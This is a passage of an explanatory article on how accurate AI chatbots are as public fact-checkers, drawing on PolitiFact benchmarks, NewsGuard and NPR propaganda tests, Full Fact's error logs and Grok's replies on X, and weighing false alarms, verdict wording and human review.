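The most consistent difference between the experiments that found large benefits and those that didn't is the AI's accuracy. Where benefits were large, the AI was right at least 80% of the time, or the researchers had chosen either the items or the side the AI argued for. People followed He and colleagues' chatbot even when it was wrong, so its benefit would shrink quickly if it made more mistakes.

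The evidence on hedging is less direct. Wu and colleagues showed that people misread answers that express uncertainty, but nobody has given participants the same headlines and equally accurate fact checks in both plain and hedged wording. The effect of conversation is also hard to separate from the effects of accuracy and clear verdicts. Conversation gives people more evidence and lets them raise their own objections, but participants in the conversation experiments also had to engage with the chatbot, whereas the 2024 participants could skim a paragraph.

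The kind of claim affects how much a fact check can help the reader, as well as how well the AI can check it. Someone who firmly believes a false claim has more room to improve than someone reading an obviously satirical headline.

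## What does the study imply for using newer AI models as public fact-checkers?

The 2024 study is a poor guide to how often current chatbots are wrong, because the main ones can now search the web and ChatGPT could not in January 2023. Its warning about readers has held up better, since people still followed a more accurate chatbot when it was wrong about a headline. The value of AI fact checks therefore depends on how often they are right about the claims people want checked. Web search helps most with claims that journalists have already investigated, and much less with new images and breaking news.

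Web search also exposed chatbots to unreliable websites, while AI companies made them more likely to answer. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests ten leading chatbots on false claims in the news. According to The Decoder, the share of responses containing false information rose from 18% to 35% between August 2024 and August 2025, while refusals fell from 31% to zero. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the rise to web access and the fall in refusals.

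If all the other responses were correct rebuttals, their share also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the error rate rose from 26% to 35%. Roughly half of the overall rise in errors therefore came from answering questions they would previously have declined.

### Web search and curated evidence

In November 2025, the team that ran the 2024 experiment published a much larger test of accuracy, which involved no readers. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 6,137 claims that PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and 2024. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer that they lacked enough information.

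The researchers scored the models with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each rating, precision (P) is how often the model was right when it chose that rating, and recall (R) is the share of claims with that rating that the model identified correctly. F1 combines them as 2PR / (P + R), and macro F1 is the average F1 across the six ratings. If all six were equally common, random guessing would score about 0.17.

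| What the model had to work with | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Its own knowledge | About 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Added reasoning before the answer | 0.06 higher on average, but 0.03 lower for one Google model |
| Web search, OpenAI models | 0.50 higher for GPT-4o, 0.35 higher for GPT-4o mini |
| Web search, Google models | Lower than without search |
| Curated evidence, standard models | 0.26 to 0.66 higher, with a best score of 0.90 |

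The abstract calls the gains from search "moderate", which understates them for OpenAI's models. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that GPT-4o scored only 0.27 from its own knowledge, so search raised it to about 0.77. Google's models hardly ever cited a web page, and the researchers think the models had trouble finding useful ones.

The curated evidence came from a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles. For each claim, the researchers gave the model the most similar summaries, which raised macro F1 by 233% on average.

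That result is less impressive than it sounds, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. When the researchers retrieved six summaries for each claim, the right one was among them for 98% of claims, so the model mostly had to identify it and repeat the rating. A model using web search had to find PolitiFact's article on its own, and GPT-4o linked to it in only 46% of its answers.

DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are held back by a lack of access to the right information rather than by how they reason about it. Their test supports the claim about access better than the claim about reasoning, because the summaries included verdicts. Removing the verdicts would have shown how well the models could weigh evidence for themselves.

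Curated evidence could still be very useful on a social media platform, since politicians and hoaxers repeat themselves and a model could match new posts to old fact checks. Each human fact check would then reach more people, but this wouldn't help with claims nobody has checked. Most of the claims were older than the test, so it didn't measure how well models check breaking news. The 15 models date from 2024 and early 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them, so the scores without evidence probably understate what current models can do.

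### Foreign propaganda and fake pictures

Two tests from the summer of 2026 used newer models on recent claims, and their results seem to conflict. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American public broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories that China, Iran or Russia had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one worded as if the story were true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had actually shelled. In mid-July they put the questions to six chatbots with web access and to four search engines.

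The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. They did not challenge the stories at all in 12 of 180 answers, or 7%, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. The remaining answers, nearly a fifth, mixed accurate and misleading statements. The search engines failed on 18 of 120 results pages, or 15%, meaning that every relevant link on the first page repeated the false story. The AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the links. Google's summaries mostly debunked the stories, but Microsoft Bing's mostly did not.

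All 15 stories were false, so the test can't show how often chatbots reject true news, which was ChatGPT's main weakness in 2023.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found many more problems. In February 2026 it began asking ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Google's Gemini about claims it was investigating, just before it published its own articles. In five months it recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Some involved several models. At least 27 of the 33 pre-publication errors concerned pictures or videos. Grok, ChatGPT and one version of Gemini accepted a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real, and Grok and ChatGPT both mistook a fire in Glasgow for one in Tel Aviv. Full Fact did not report how many questions it asked, so its results don't give an error rate.

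Much of the difference probably comes from timing. Full Fact asked its questions before its own fact checks were online, while some of the propaganda stories had been circulating for months and NewsGuard had already investigated them. Research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others supports this explanation. According to Abu-Fadel, models in that research rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the rest.

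Full Fact also repeated its questions after publishing. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair window then answered correctly, often citing the charity's article. Two versions of Gemini still described a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission as real.

Pictures and videos are also harder to check than written claims. A model can look for reports that contradict a story about a monastery, but for a video of a fire it has to work out where and when someone filmed it. Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (August 2025) described at least ten clips that Google's image search tool failed to recognise as misleading.

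Full Fact's method may have added to the errors. It used programming interfaces instead of the consumer apps, and its questions contained links to social media posts instead of the image files. OpenAI objected to both. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that Gemini's website "consistently debunked" the same claims. But Google ran that check after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when the charity's articles were already available, so the check doesn't show what the website would have answered earlier.

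More ordinary questions produce mixed results. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehood on the more sensitive civic questions, though models sometimes gave outdated rules as current. DW reported that a study by 22 public broadcasters found at least one significant problem in 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news, and major factual errors in 20%. The 45% includes faults such as poor sourcing, so it is much higher than the rate of wrong verdicts.

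### Fact-checking on X and Facebook

People already use chatbots as fact-checkers on a large scale. On the social network X, users can tag Grok or Perplexity in a reply and ask whether a post is true. Renault and colleagues counted 1,671,841 such requests in English between February and September 2025, or about 7,000 a day. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Indicator's report on the same research gives a lower estimate of almost 1.4 million.

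Grok's ratings matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. The bots were less reliable than a second fact-checker, but the gap is smaller than their percentages alone suggest. Versions of Grok accessed through the API agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, so tests that use APIs can overstate how well the public chatbot performs. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true for Perplexity.

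X also has Community Notes, short user-written corrections that appear under a post once people with differing views rate them helpful. Grok and Perplexity mostly agreed with the notes about which posts were misleading, but judged 21% to 28% of those posts true, according to *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026). Users began submitting substantially fewer new notes around the time the Grok bot launched in March 2025. They may have begun asking Grok instead, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

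Chatbots check claims better when someone has already published a correction, so replacing human fact-checkers with AI could weaken the evidence that AI relies on. Facebook's owner, Meta, announced in January 2025 that it would end its partnerships with professional fact-checkers and adopt community notes instead.

Grok's problems on X resemble those in Full Fact's test. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes how users turned to Grok when large amounts of recycled war footage and AI-generated scenes were circulating, although xAI had not designed it mainly for fact-checking. Glauser cites an Al Jazeera report that Grok wrongly blamed a transgender pilot for a helicopter crash.

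X has also let AI systems write Community Notes. One research team ran such a system on the live platform for three months, according to an abstract quoted by Human Progress. The system searched the web and X, could handle images and video, and drafted notes with evidence. The researchers call the capabilities of LLMs for this work "promising". Users rate each note before it appears under the post, which is an important difference from Grok's replies.

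### Why errors on true news matter so much

Most of these tests focus on false claims, but most of the news people see is true. DeVerna and colleagues raise this in their 2024 paper and call for research on how the mix of true and false content affects AI fact-checking results. A simple calculation with invented figures shows why the mix matters.

Suppose 950 of 1,000 posts are true and 50 are false. An AI fact-checker that wrongly flags 5% of the true posts will produce about 48 false alarms. Even if it also flags all 50 false posts, nearly half of its flags will be wrong.

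| True posts wrongly flagged | False alarms | Correct flags, at most | Share of flags that are wrong, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 190 | 50 | 79% |
| 5% | 47.5 | 50 | 49% |
| 1% | 9.5 | 50 | 16% |

The first row uses ChatGPT's error rate on true headlines in 2023, when it judged four out of 20 false. That sample is far too small to predict results on a real platform, but the row shows how a model can catch 90% of false headlines and still be a bad fact-checker for a news feed.

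The calculation gives every flag equal weight. A correct warning about a dangerous medical hoax may outweigh several false alarms about minor political stories, especially if the hoax reaches far more people.

### Every post or only on request?

Putting a fact check under every post would reach people who wouldn't think to ask for one. It would also expose everyone to the model's mistakes, including ones about true posts that nobody had doubted. Mistakes about true headlines clearly lowered belief in them in the forced condition of the 2024 experiment.

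Checking posts only on request should produce fewer false alarms, because people probably ask about posts that already look suspicious. If 500 of the 1,000 posts in the invented example were false, the same 5% error rate would give 25 false alarms and up to 500 correct flags, so about one warning in 20 would be wrong.

Someone who firmly believes a false post has little reason to ask for a fact check. DeVerna and colleagues think making fact checks optional is unlikely to help, though their evidence is weak because participants chose which ones to open.

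X combines the two designs because one person asks Grok, but everyone who reads the thread can see the answer, including people who never doubted the post. Platforms could also run automatic checks in the background and show only those that match an existing human fact check, which would limit warnings to cases where the evidence is good.

### Verdicts and uncertainty

A plain verdict is easier to understand than hedged prose, which people often misread. A warning can also fail if it comes late in an answer, as NPR's test shows. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Wack told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing but do little good after a long passage of disinformation.

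Plain verdicts have a drawback when the model is wrong, because they give readers less reason to be careful. They are also a poor fit for some political claims. PolitiFact uses six ratings because many statements are partly true or leave out something important, and a model that must choose between "true" and "false" will lose that information. A fact check could give its verdict first, then the main evidence and any serious doubt in the next sentence. This seems a sensible compromise, but it is untested.

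Deciding what to show is harder when the model can't reach a verdict. ChatGPT's answer "It is possible" may have made two false headlines seem more believable. A label such as "unverifiable" avoids that impression, but in one of He and colleagues' experiments it also lowered trust in true headlines. Most headlines in a real feed are true. Showing nothing avoids both problems, but readers who are used to seeing warnings may take a missing one as approval.

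Another option is to tell users that no reliable reports are available yet and send the claim to a person. Cameron Martel, who led the research on warning labels, suggested to Glauser that AI systems refer breaking news and claims they can't easily verify to human fact-checkers. This would use people where models are weakest, but the platform would have to pay for enough of them, and Martel sees little corporate will to do so.

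### Human review before publication

A human reviewer could catch the most harmful errors, such as calling a true story false, but checking every answer would remove most of AI's speed advantage. At 7,000 requests a day, ten-minute reviews would take nearly 1,200 hours of work daily, and many of the posts would have finished spreading by the time they were reviewed.

Reviewing only the "false" verdicts would take far less work. In the first invented example, with a 5% error rate, people would check at most 98 posts instead of 1,000. They would miss the false posts that the AI had labeled true, but they could remove most of the false alarms before the public saw them.

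A confident AI answer can also sway reviewers, so asking them to judge the claim before they see the answer, as in Berger and colleagues' tie-breaking method, may work better than asking them to approve a draft. Community Notes costs less than professional review because it spreads the work among many volunteers, but they still need time to rate each note and may not be experts in the subject.

### Is an imperfect fact check better than none?

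DeVerna and colleagues call for caution and more research, but say their results should not discourage people from exploring the technology. DeVerna told PsyPost the team was confident it could "improve society" if people used it carefully. After the 2025 follow-up, the researchers recommended retrieval from carefully curated sources as the most dependable basis for AI fact-checking, and advised ordinary users to be careful with chatbots.

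The opposing case is that most claims will never get a human fact check, so people should compare AI with what they would otherwise have, which is often a search engine or nothing. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher at the University of Washington Bothell, told NPR that a teacher whose students got three quarters of such questions right with an ordinary search "would be ecstatic". Chatbots can also find corrections that a reader would miss. In one of Caulfield's examples, the only article debunking a conspiracy theory was in Turkish.

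The case for using chatbots as public fact-checkers didn't hold for ChatGPT in 2023, since participants who saw its fact checks were no better at judging headlines than those who saw none. The case is much stronger for current chatbots when someone asks about a claim that reliable sources have already covered. For a dramatic picture posted an hour ago, waiting may still be safer than trusting the chatbot's first answer.
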